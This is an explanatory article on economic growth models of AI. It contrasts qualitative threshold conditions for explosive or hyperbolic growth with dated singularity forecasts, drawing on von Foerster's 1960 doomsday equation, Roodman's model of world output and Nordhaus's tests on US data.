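# Conditions for Explosive Growth versus Dated Forecasts in Economic Models of AI

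## What growth models of AI produce, and which results their authors stand behind

Economic models of AI-driven growth are systems of equations that link an economy's output to its workers, machines and technology. Economists use them to study whether growth would stay near its past rate (about 2 percent a year per person in the richest countries since 1900), rise, or enter a self-reinforcing acceleration as machines take over work that people do now. Some results are qualitative, such as a condition under which growth accelerates, while others are numbers with dates, and papers often report both. For example, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition, with no date attached, under which growth becomes faster than exponential. The same abstract reports a simulation that reaches a singularity, the point at which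 output becomes infinite in the model, within six years.

### Six kinds of output

It helps to sort such results by how much they commit their authors to. From the least ambitious to the most:

- A sign is the direction of an effect, with no size attached. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the field that they revised in 2025, conclude that fully automating production would raise the growth rate and lower the share of income that goes to workers.
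- A comparative static is the direction in which an outcome moves when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. In the simplest model that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, discuss, long-run growth rises with the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines do.
- A threshold condition is an inequality in the parameters that decides the growth regime: whether growth slows, holds steady or keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on an index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent.
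- A scenario is a worked-out path that follows from chosen assumptions and carries no probability. Aghion, Jones and Jones simulate an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year.
- A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tentatively put the chance of growth above 30 percent a year this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI, according to the summary by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*.
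- A point forecast is a single number for a stated date or, for a singularity, the date itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's expectation of a singularity around 2045 is one.

Each step down this list adds something that can be wrong. A sign depends only on the model's structure being right. Applying a threshold condition also requires measured parameters, to tell which side of the threshold the economy is on, and a scenario requires a starting point and a path for every input. A forecast adds the claim that the real economy will follow that path. The six-year singularity is a scenario, but a reader who counts six years forward from the publication date turns it into a point forecast.

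### Tasks, machines and weak links

The usual starting point is a list of tasks that together make output. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Automation then has a narrow meaning: a task moves from labor to capital, the economist's word for machines, computers and buildings. The economist Joseph Zeira set this up in 1998, and Aghion and colleagues build on it. Before automation, one unit of labor produces one unit of a task. Afterwards one unit of capital does. In the simplest version output is

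Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A technology, K capital, L labor and α the automation share. If technology improves at a rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1−α), because part of the extra output becomes extra machines, which make more output again. With g at 1 percent, moving α from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.5 to 2 percent.

Under this formula, two centuries of automation should have kept raising both growth and capital's share of income, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore change the assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another.

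Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution. The first version of Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), defines it as the percentage by which buyers shift their relative purchases towards an input when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, since people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price, and high for factory-made and handmade goods.

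Two tasks are enough to show why the number one is the dividing line. Suppose a product needs both tasks in equal measure, and the economy starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. Machines then take over the first task and multiply it, while people go on doing the second at the old pace. The standard formula for a constant elasticity gives these outputs:

| Elasticity of substitution | First task × 10 | First task × 1,000 | Upper limit on output |
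|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

In the first row, output is Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. As machines do more of the first task, 1/X₁ approaches zero and output approaches 2X₂, so the second task, which people do, becomes a weak link. From there, output can rise much only if more people work on the second task or machines become able to do it.

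The evidence supports the top row more than the lower ones. Trammell and Korinek put the current elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at no more than one.

With weak links, automation works like an improvement in labor rather than in capital, as Aghion and colleagues show. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, the same workforce moves to the other half, and each of those tasks gets twice as many people. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and nothing else improves, growth settles at a steady exponential rate. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third because the goods that machines make become so cheap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, attribute the main benefit of automation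 to replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines, and weak links are tasks where this has not happened yet. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

One objection is that the list of tasks is not fixed. Web developers and data scientists do work nobody did a century ago, so counting how many of today's tasks AI can do may understate the distance to full automation. Trammell and Korinek accept this only up to a point, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

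### Ideas, people and machines

In the models described so far, technology improves by itself. In reality, somebody has to do the research, and the research keeps getting harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found rising research effort and falling research productivity everywhere else they looked.

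The usual way to write this down comes from the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ / A^β

Here L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is normally below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and β is positive, because each advance makes the next one harder. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research: the percentage rise in the level of technology that eventually follows from 1 percent more research input. Trammell and Korinek take a value of about one third for the whole economy from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, the research workforce has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent, and if the workforce stays constant, technology growth fades away. The ratio varies greatly between fields. The same review gives roughly 5 for semiconductors, if the industry borrowed nothing from progress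 elsewhere, and more than 1 for the efficiency of AI software.

In Davidson's account, the extra researchers of the past came from population growth. Ideas raised output, output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop sped up growth for some ten thousand years. It broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth at the economic frontier has been roughly constant since about 1900. More output no longer leads to more people, but it still buys more machines, so the loop can resume if machines can do people's work in research as well as production.

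Closing the loop does not guarantee that growth accelerates, because new ideas also become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek derive the balance between these two effects, assuming that the population is constant and that the capital stock grows as fast as output. In their derivation, α is the weight of machines in production and ξ is their weight in research.

1. Technology that is 1 percent better raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. Once this has run its course there are 1/(1−α) percent more machines.
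2. Those machines add ξ/(1−α) percent to research.
3. The better technology has meanwhile made further progress β percent harder.

If ξ/(1−α) is greater than β, every advance raises the growth rate. Growth is then hyperbolic, which means the equations reach infinity at a finite date, called the singularity date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, growth dwindles unless the population grows.

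If machines do all research and returns to research are one third, the inequality holds only if α, capital's weight in production, exceeds two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu get nearly the same threshold, 0.68, from a returns estimate of 0.32. Capital's weight today is about a third, which gives the feedback loop half the strength it needs, so on these numbers automated research alone would not cause explosive growth. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is that returns to research are higher in chips and software.

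The inequality assumes an elasticity of exactly one, the middle row of the table. Aghion and colleagues show that with an elasticity below one, the scarce human input limits growth, and growth does not explode until machines can do every task. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over this assumption and how fast the last human tasks will disappear.

### Two meanings of "explosive"

Economists use "explosive" to describe either the speed of growth or the shape of its path. Davidson uses it for growth of world output above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure but measure each year against the highest earlier output, so that a recovery from a crash does not count. Other authors use it for the shape. Aghion and colleagues call it a "Type II" growth explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time, and a "Type I" explosion when the growth rate rises without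 bound but is finite at every date. Davidson and colleagues apply "explosive" to any faster-than-exponential growth. It is clearer to keep "explosive growth" for growth above 30 percent a year and "hyperbolic growth" for output that becomes infinite in finite time, because an economy can have either without the other.

Erdil and Besiroglu provide a case of explosive growth with no singularity, in which output rises enormously but is finite in every year. In this model, technology does not improve. Investment buys AI workers as well as ordinary machines, so labor grows with output. The economy settles at a constant growth rate, which exceeds 30 percent if an AI system that replaces one worker is cheap enough. They estimate that such a system costs about $15,000, based on the price of computing and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, the economy has to save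 about 20 percent of its income to grow that fast, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

Most of human history is the reverse case. The world economy was on a path whose equations end in a singularity, yet growth never came near 30 percent a year. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson reports that a hyperbolic curve fits these data well and, if extended, reaches infinity by 2047. Growth would eventually have passed 30 percent on that path, but the economy left it first.

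This is also why a threshold condition does not fix a date. Aghion and colleagues give a formula for the simplest hyperbolic case, in which the growth rate of technology equals A^φ. Growth is hyperbolic whenever φ is above zero, and the time left until the singularity is 1/(φ × the current growth rate). If current growth is 2 percent, the singularity is 50 years away when φ is 1 and 500 years away when φ is 0.1, though both economies meet the condition. Even in the faster one, growth passes 30 percent only in about the last three years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their own result, likewise says that output may take many decades to diverge in economies just past the threshold, and calls the finding "a statement about possibility".

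Faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a singularity. The usual equations make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of the current level, A, and when that power is above one, A always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this result comes from the choice of a power. If improvement is instead proportional to A times the logarithm of A, growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord adds that a singularity has a physical requirement that the usual equations obscure. Each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, whether to train a model or to run an experiment, and that time must shrink rapidly towards zero.

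Hardly any of the researchers who calculate a singularity date expect output to become infinite then. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and in the 2020 version of their review Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules it out. They consider the relevant case to be growth that resembles the hyperbolic path until land, energy or something else runs short.

### What Trammell and Korinek's review sets out to do

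In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek set out to clarify the conditions under which AI could transform the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They write that they "do not offer assessments of the probability of particular scenarios".

Their summary table contains no growth rates or years, only symbols for a higher long-run growth rate, a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, hyperbolic growth, and an ambiguous effect. If machines substitute well for people in production and nothing else is scarce, the growth rate keeps rising and labor's share of income falls to zero. If a natural resource is scarce, the growth rate is higher than before but steady. They calculate that if natural resources earn 5 percent of income, full automation would multiply the steady growth rate more than tenfold. Automating research alone can lead to anything from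 modestly higher growth to hyperbolic growth, depending on the strength of the feedback. In models where each invention wipes out the profits of the one before, the effect on growth could be positive or negative. They think little can be said today about wages.

Trammell and Korinek are slightly less restrained in their conclusion, where they write that such changes could arrive "within decades or even years". They base that timing on trends in AI capabilities and on other people's forecasts, not on any of the symbols in the table. The forecasts include a median date of 2033 for human-level AI on the prediction platform Metaculus, which draws in part on simulations that Trammell and Korinek describe as partly speculative.

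Erdil and Besiroglu do give odds, putting the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against much confidence in that figure, partly because it relies on using growth models far outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

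## The 1960 growth equation that predicted 13 November 2026

One growth model has already reached its singularity date. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, it was around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Many singularity dates in the economics of AI come from the same equation, so the reasons it failed matter for those forecasts too.

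### A curve through 24 estimates

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser, because its members compete for food and space. That assumption works for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for humans. People communicate, so they can act together against nature, and a larger population may do this better. The growth rate should then rise with the number of people, N:

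growth rate of N = a₀ N^(1/k)

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that brought the curve closest to them. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent is so near to one that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles each time half of the remaining years have gone by. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 percent. The margin on the date was 5.5 years either way, and the three calculated that Napoleon, with the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 30 years.

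The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast was conditional on growth continuing on the pattern of the previous two thousand years, as the paper's subtitle stated. Newspapers and magazines tended to drop this condition, as in the Science News (1960) headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*.

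Von Foerster and colleagues did not want the condition to hold. They end by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to keep population constant, which they calculated would require roughly halving the birth rate. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before finite resources stopped population growth. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern, who examined von Foerster's archive, finds the intent less clear, since von Foerster defended the calculation in *Science*'s letters pages and then never wrote about human population again.

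### What population did instead

Demographers disliked the paper. One critic, Harold Dorn, predicted two years later that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a report in *Science* that Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces. In fact it took three decades. Through the 1970s and 1980s the equation beat most demographers' projections, as the news site bdnews24 recounts in *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). Halfway to doomsday, in 1994, population was even ahead of schedule, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

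After that, the predicted and actual populations diverged quickly. The formula gives more than 25 billion people for 2020 and about 205 billion for 1 January 2026.

Population growth fell behind the formula before total population did. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman dates the peak growth rate to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and by 2020 the rate had halved. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026, which passes 2.1 percent in about 1980 and keeps rising. Actual growth was therefore too slow from 1980 at the latest. The totals still looked right for more than another decade because population had been ahead of the curve.

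The forecast fails even allowing for its margin of error. If the singularity were due at the late end of the range, in the middle of 2032, the formula would still put population at 33 billion on 13 November 2026, four times the real figure. The 5.5-year margin measures how precisely the old data determine the curve, assuming that the curve continues to apply.

When the date arrived, commentators disagreed about what the failed prediction showed. The economist Javier Birchenall, in a *Science* article quoted by Slashdot, called the failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha replied that this misses the joke, and that von Foerster's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. In Gibbs's article, Cohen said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true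 of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which called for people to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted the conditional forecast, because its condition failed. But the same defence applies to any conditional forecast whose condition fails, and it doesn't help a reader who wanted to know how many people there would be.

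### Why one equation gives a sturdy condition and a fragile date

Take any quantity x, such as population or output, that follows

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

Its growth rate is g = a·x^e, so whenever x rises by 1 percent, the growth rate rises by e percent of itself. Since x is rising at rate g, the growth rate must be rising at rate e·g, which means dg/dt = e·g². Put differently, 1/g falls by e every year. If growth starts at g₀, then

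g(t) = g₀ / (1 − e·g₀·t)

and growth becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, after 1/(e·g₀) years. This is the formula that Aghion, Jones and Jones give for technology, with e in place of their φ.

With growth at 2 percent, 1/g starts at 50. If e is 1, 1/g falls by 1 each year and reaches zero in 50 years. If e is negative, 1/g rises and growth slows permanently. The third column shows how the date would change if the estimate of e were off by 0.05 in either direction.

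| e | Years to the singularity | If e is off by up to 0.05 | Growth after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 to 53 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 91 to 111 | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 333 to 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 833 to never | 2.0% |
| −0.1 | never | never | 1.9% |

The growth regime depends only on the sign of e, while the date of the singularity depends on its size, so an error in e generally affects the regime less than the date. An economist who is sure that e is between 0.1 and 1 knows the regime, but can place the singularity only between 50 and 500 years away. The date is least certain when e is close to zero, where a small error in e moves the singularity by centuries or eliminates it.

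Near the threshold, however, the regime makes little difference over a century. If e is 0.01, growth after 100 years is 2.04 percent and the economy is 7.5 times its original size. If e is −0.01, growth is 1.96 percent and the economy is 7.2 times its original size. Only the first economy ever reaches a singularity, after 5,000 years, and people living in either one could not easily tell which it was.

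### When the condition itself fails

The 1960 curve had an e (1/k in von Foerster's equation) of 1.01, far from the threshold. This is the top row of the table, where errors in e change the date least. The forecast failed because e did not stay at 1.01. Since 1968, population has more than doubled while its growth rate has halved, which corresponds to an e of about −0.9. Growth went from hyperbolic to slowing, so the forecast was wrong about the type of growth as well as the date.

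Better statistics would not have caught this. The economist Michael Kremer later fitted a similar equation to a million years of population data ending in 1960, just before fertility fell worldwide. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that Kremer estimated the exponent at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. His estimate was about eleven standard errors above zero, even though the exponent was about to turn negative.

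Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep feeding a growing population, and DeGeurin grants that they were right. But higher output stopped leading to more people, because people who grew richer stopped having more children. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Nater (2026) notes in *Experts* that two thirds of the world's people now live in countries with fertility below 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population stable.

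A threshold condition is robust to errors in measuring e, but not to a change in the behavior that made e positive. The feedback from output to workers is also the link to watch for AI, since automation would restore it by letting the economy build workers.

### Roodman's version for world output

Roodman repeated the 1960 exercise with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, partly because output is a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate. The 2047 date that Davidson reported comes from this work. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people living on $400 a year each produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars.

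The early figures are rough and far apart (the first two are 5,000 years apart, the last two nine), and history is full of shocks such as plagues and wars. A smooth curve handles neither problem well. Roodman borrowed a method from finance that adds a random disturbance at every instant:

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ, which is usually negative, represents wear and loss. B has the same role as e. The shocks carry forward, so a plague in one century delays later growth. Roodman chose the constants that made each observation as probable as possible given the one before, then ran the model thousands of times to get a range of possible histories. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in some runs and still has not by 5000 CE in others.

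The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median year of the singularity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance of avoiding the singularity forever is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible.

Here too, the sign of B is more stable than the date. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data, and B was between 0.43 and 0.63 in all of them. Extending the series back to a million years ago moved the median date from 2047 to 2041. Then including every year since 1950, instead of one per decade, moved it to 2060.

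A more serious problem with 2047 is that it implies faster growth than the economy has had. In the model, the expected growth rate depends on the size of the economy. With B at 0.55, a curve that becomes infinite in 2047 has to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, the formula gives a singularity date close to 2070. Roodman found the same mismatch by fitting the model to the data up to each date and checking the next observation against its predictions. Growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and has been surprisingly slow since 1990. The population data showed a similar slowdown in the 1970s, though Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns in output ended in new bursts of innovation.

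Roodman does not dismiss the result, because the equation is closely related to standard growth models. Those models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology, or the workforce, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If societies can invest in every input, including technology, growth tends to accelerate or collapse. Suppose labor, capital, skills and technology all double. Output then quadruples, because twice the labor, capital and skills are used twice as productively, and this allows a still larger increase in inputs in the next round.

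Roodman calls his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but adds, "That and a dollar will buy you an apple." The simulated ranges don't account for uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. He advises reading the projection as an indication of direction. If the long-run pattern continues, another large but finite acceleration will come, most plausibly through AI. The economy could also collapse. When Roodman added depletable natural resources to the model, the simulated take-off exhausted them and output crashed. He also notes that the model keeps its constants fixed even though people change their behavior as circumstances change, an omission that had already made the 1960 curve fail.

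## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for work on climate change, worked out which ordinary statistics should change if an economy is heading for a singularity, then looked for those changes in the United States. Von Foerster and Roodman, by contrast, both drew a curve through long-run totals and extended it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) hoped the tests would serve as "a running scoreboard". The 2017 paper revised a draft from September 2015 and was published as Nordhaus (2021).

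Nordhaus uses "Singularity" to mean growth passing 20 percent a year. This threshold is lower than the one for explosive growth, and it doesn't require output to become infinite.

### Information and "stuff"

Between 1940 and 2014 the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year, yet productivity growth was slower at the end of that period than in the middle. Nordhaus explains this by noting that an economy also needs "stuff", meaning labor, energy, materials and everything else except information. Cheap computing transforms the economy only if people can use it in place of stuff. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one in either consumption or production, growth rises. If it is below one in both, progress in computing "will eventually be irrelevant to the economy".

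On the demand side, growth depends on how households divide their spending. Suppose an economy makes information and handicrafts, and productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information but not at all in handicrafts. As information gets cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on it if the elasticity is above one, and total consumption growth climbs towards 10 percent. If the elasticity is below one, the share spent on handicrafts grows instead and growth fades. Davidson notes that this happened with farming. Once people had plenty of food, they valued more of it much less, so further gains on farms did little for total growth. Growth can only rise to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so demand alone cannot produce a singularity.

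Nordhaus tested this on US spending in 89 categories since 1929. Over the whole period, categories with falling relative prices tended to lose share, which suggests inelastic demand. The drag on growth was only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Between 1990 and 2013 the estimated effect had the opposite sign, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Production has no such ceiling, because machines help to make more machines. Nordhaus writes output as Y = F(AK, L), where better technology A makes capital K more effective and L is labor. Growth is then

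growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

where α is capital's weight in production, which equals its share of income if markets are competitive. What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor:

- Below one, α falls towards zero as effective capital becomes plentiful, and output per person stops growing.
- At exactly one, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate.
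- Above one, α rises towards one, until output is simply proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK. If people save a fraction s of output, capital grows at the rate s·c·A, ignoring wear and tear. Since A keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

The stagnation in the first case depends on assuming that all technical progress goes into machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the more general condition that, with an elasticity below one, long-run growth needs technology that also makes workers more productive.

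In the third case, growth accelerates even though innovation does not, since A improves at a constant rate. Output is finite at every date, so this is a "Type I" explosion in Aghion and colleagues' terms, not hyperbolic growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that the tests do not distinguish between the two.

Nordhaus simulated the third case with constant labor, A rising by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but wages are also growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, because total income grows faster than labor's share shrinks.

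### Six tests on US data

If the United States were on this path, several statistics should already be moving. The table gives the six signs in the 2017 revision.

| Test | Sign predicted | US data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity between capital and labor | Above one | Nonfarm business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: 0.66 to 1.12, depending on method | None |
| 2. Productivity growth | Rising | TFP, 1890–2014 | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | None |
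| 3. Capital's share of income | Rising | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | 2100, give or take 20 years |
| 4. Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Private capital, 1960–2012 | Negative: falling slowly | None |
| 5. Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Private capital, 1960–2012 | Positive: from 4.6% to 10.1% | More than 100 years away |
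| 6. TFP growth outside computing | Rising, if statisticians are missing gains from computing | Industry data, 1987–2014 | Negative: no general acceleration | None |

Three tests are negative, one is ambiguous and two are weakly positive. Other sources give different counts because Nordhaus changed the list of tests, but two tests pass in every version. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog about the 2015 draft, counts four wrong signs out of six and treats the elasticity as a separate failure. Davidson counts five failures out of seven in the published article.

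The first test matters most because the elasticity is the threshold condition itself, but its results are the least conclusive. For 1948–2014, Nordhaus estimates an elasticity of 1.08 if he assumes that technical progress favored neither capital nor labor, and 0.66 if he allows a steady bias. Earlier studies are just as divided, with estimates from 0.7 for US manufacturing to 1.25 in an international comparison. Nordhaus writes that "the data speak softly if at all". The economy may be on either side of the threshold, as with an e close to zero in the 1960 equation.

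The fifth test passes because of software and research, not hardware. Computers' share of the capital stock fell from 0.7 percent in 1990 to 0.5 percent in 2012. Firms had far more computing power, but its price fell faster than its quantity rose.

Test 6 addresses the objection that official statistics miss much of what computing does. If statisticians understate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline appears to fly more passengers with the same equipment, and its measured productivity jumps. Nordhaus looked for such jumps across industries and found no broad pattern.

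That leaves the computing that consumers buy, about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate its productivity growth by 10 points a year, surely an upper bound, and puts the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points (10 percent of 2.5 percent), a quarter of measured productivity growth in 2000–14. A steady error of that size still wouldn't hide an acceleration, so the test stays negative, but by a smaller margin than the 2017 text suggests.

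### From a rising share to the year 2100

Only the two positive tests produce dates. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches 80 percent. The share was about 40 percent in 2015, and Nordhaus projects it to rise by 0.47 points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent in 85 years, in 2100. He treats information capital the same way, extending its growth since 1960 until it makes up 80 percent of all capital. On the figures in the table, that would happen around 2150.

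The first date depends on several things staying constant, including the trend. Nordhaus also reports a slower trend of about 0.2 points a year since 1990. At that rate, the share would reach 80 percent in about 2215, far outside his margin of 20 years. The cause of the trend also matters. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement error, neither of which is evidence that machines are replacing workers.

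The 80 percent mark is no firmer, because it comes from a single simulation. In the growth equation above, with constant labor, a capital share of 80 percent and technology improving by 10 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year only if the capital stock grows by 15 percent. If technology improved by 20 percent a year and capital still grew by 15 percent, a capital share of 57 percent would be enough for the same output growth. On the same trend, capital's share would reach 57 percent just after 2050.

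The simulated economy is also not much like the American one. If all US capital had been improving by 10 percent a year, with capital's share at 40 percent, output would already have been growing by more than 4 percent a year. But only information capital, which is a tenth of the stock, improves at close to that rate.

Lastly, the forecast requires the elasticity to stay the same, and Nordhaus sees no reason why it should. AI that could do whole jobs would raise it, just as smaller families changed the exponent in von Foerster's equation. The 2100 date is therefore conditional on machines continuing to replace people at the pace of the early 2000s. This is close to assuming the answer, since people who expect an earlier singularity expect that pace to change.

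Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" in the opening of the published article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets the paper beside more explosive models, leaves out that qualification and reports that Nordhaus concludes that 20 percent growth is 100 years or more away.

### The scoreboard in 2026

Nordhaus's data end between 2012 and 2015, before the current wave of AI. The clearest change since then is in computing investment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, more than the Apollo program's total cost in today's money. It also cites estimates that AI investment added over a percentage point to US growth in 2025. Such estimates are too high if they include imported chips, which count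 as American investment but not as American output.

Spending on this scale probably reverses the fall in computers' share of the capital stock, which was the one complication in test 5. It could also turn test 4 positive, since the ratio of capital to output fell by only 0.2 percent a year in 2000–12. But AI chips lose their value quickly, so even very heavy spending builds up the capital stock slowly. The spending also reflects what investors expect AI to do. If they are wrong, it is a bubble, a risk that the OECD, the IMF and the Federal Reserve have all flagged.

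AI has not clearly changed productivity or capital's share, the signs most closely tied to growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) finds that AI tools make some workers more productive, but that the effect is "not yet visible in statistics" for the whole economy. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (August 2026) finds that direct estimates of AI's effect on TFP growth or capital's share are still scarce.

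Modelers therefore have to choose a number for capital's share. The August paper adds AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In its most dramatic case, where AI sets off a new industrial revolution, capital accumulation raises capital's share by 5 percentage points by 2100. That is an eighth of the rise needed to reach Nordhaus's 80 percent mark, so even economists who model a transformation need not expect a large rise in capital's share.

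### Signs that arrive late

Nordhaus is reassured that the approach to a singularity "will flash warning signals", which would give people time to prepare. In his model, the warning is a rise in capital's share that lasts for decades before growth takes off. Such an early warning may not appear when weak links hold back output.

In the economy that Aghion and colleagues simulated, for example, growth and capital's share both level off even as machines take over nearly every task. Tests 2 and 3 would be negative every year in that economy, and an economist who extrapolated the flat capital share would conclude that a singularity would never arrive. But if machines then learned the last few tasks, output would become proportional to capital and growth could take off. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of weak links, growth is also slow for decades before the large gains arrive.

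The elasticity test can mislead in the same way. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines and people are perfect substitutes within any single task, but the tasks complement one another, so at any moment capital and labor look like complements. As data accumulates, machines get better at each task. Eventually the substitution within tasks dominates, and output becomes infinite in finite time. An economist who measured the elasticity earlier would have found it below one and, by Nordhaus's criterion, ruled out a singularity.

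A rough calculation shows how much this weakens a negative result. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance of a take-off within 20 years, and that the signs never appear unless one is coming. Finding no signs should cut the estimate to about 2 percent if nine in ten take-offs would already be visible in the statistics, but only to 15 percent if three in ten would be.

Because of Nordhaus's tests, Davidson lowers his odds of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changes them for 2050 to 2100. He says he does not know how much warning such statistics give, but he guesses that they give more than GDP does and less than data on machine learning itself.

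The obvious objection to a theory that predicts normal statistics right up to the take-off is that every normal year is consistent with it. A forecaster could defend it indefinitely, and nobody could test it in time to act. Nordhaus at least specified what evidence would count against his model, and most of the evidence went against it.

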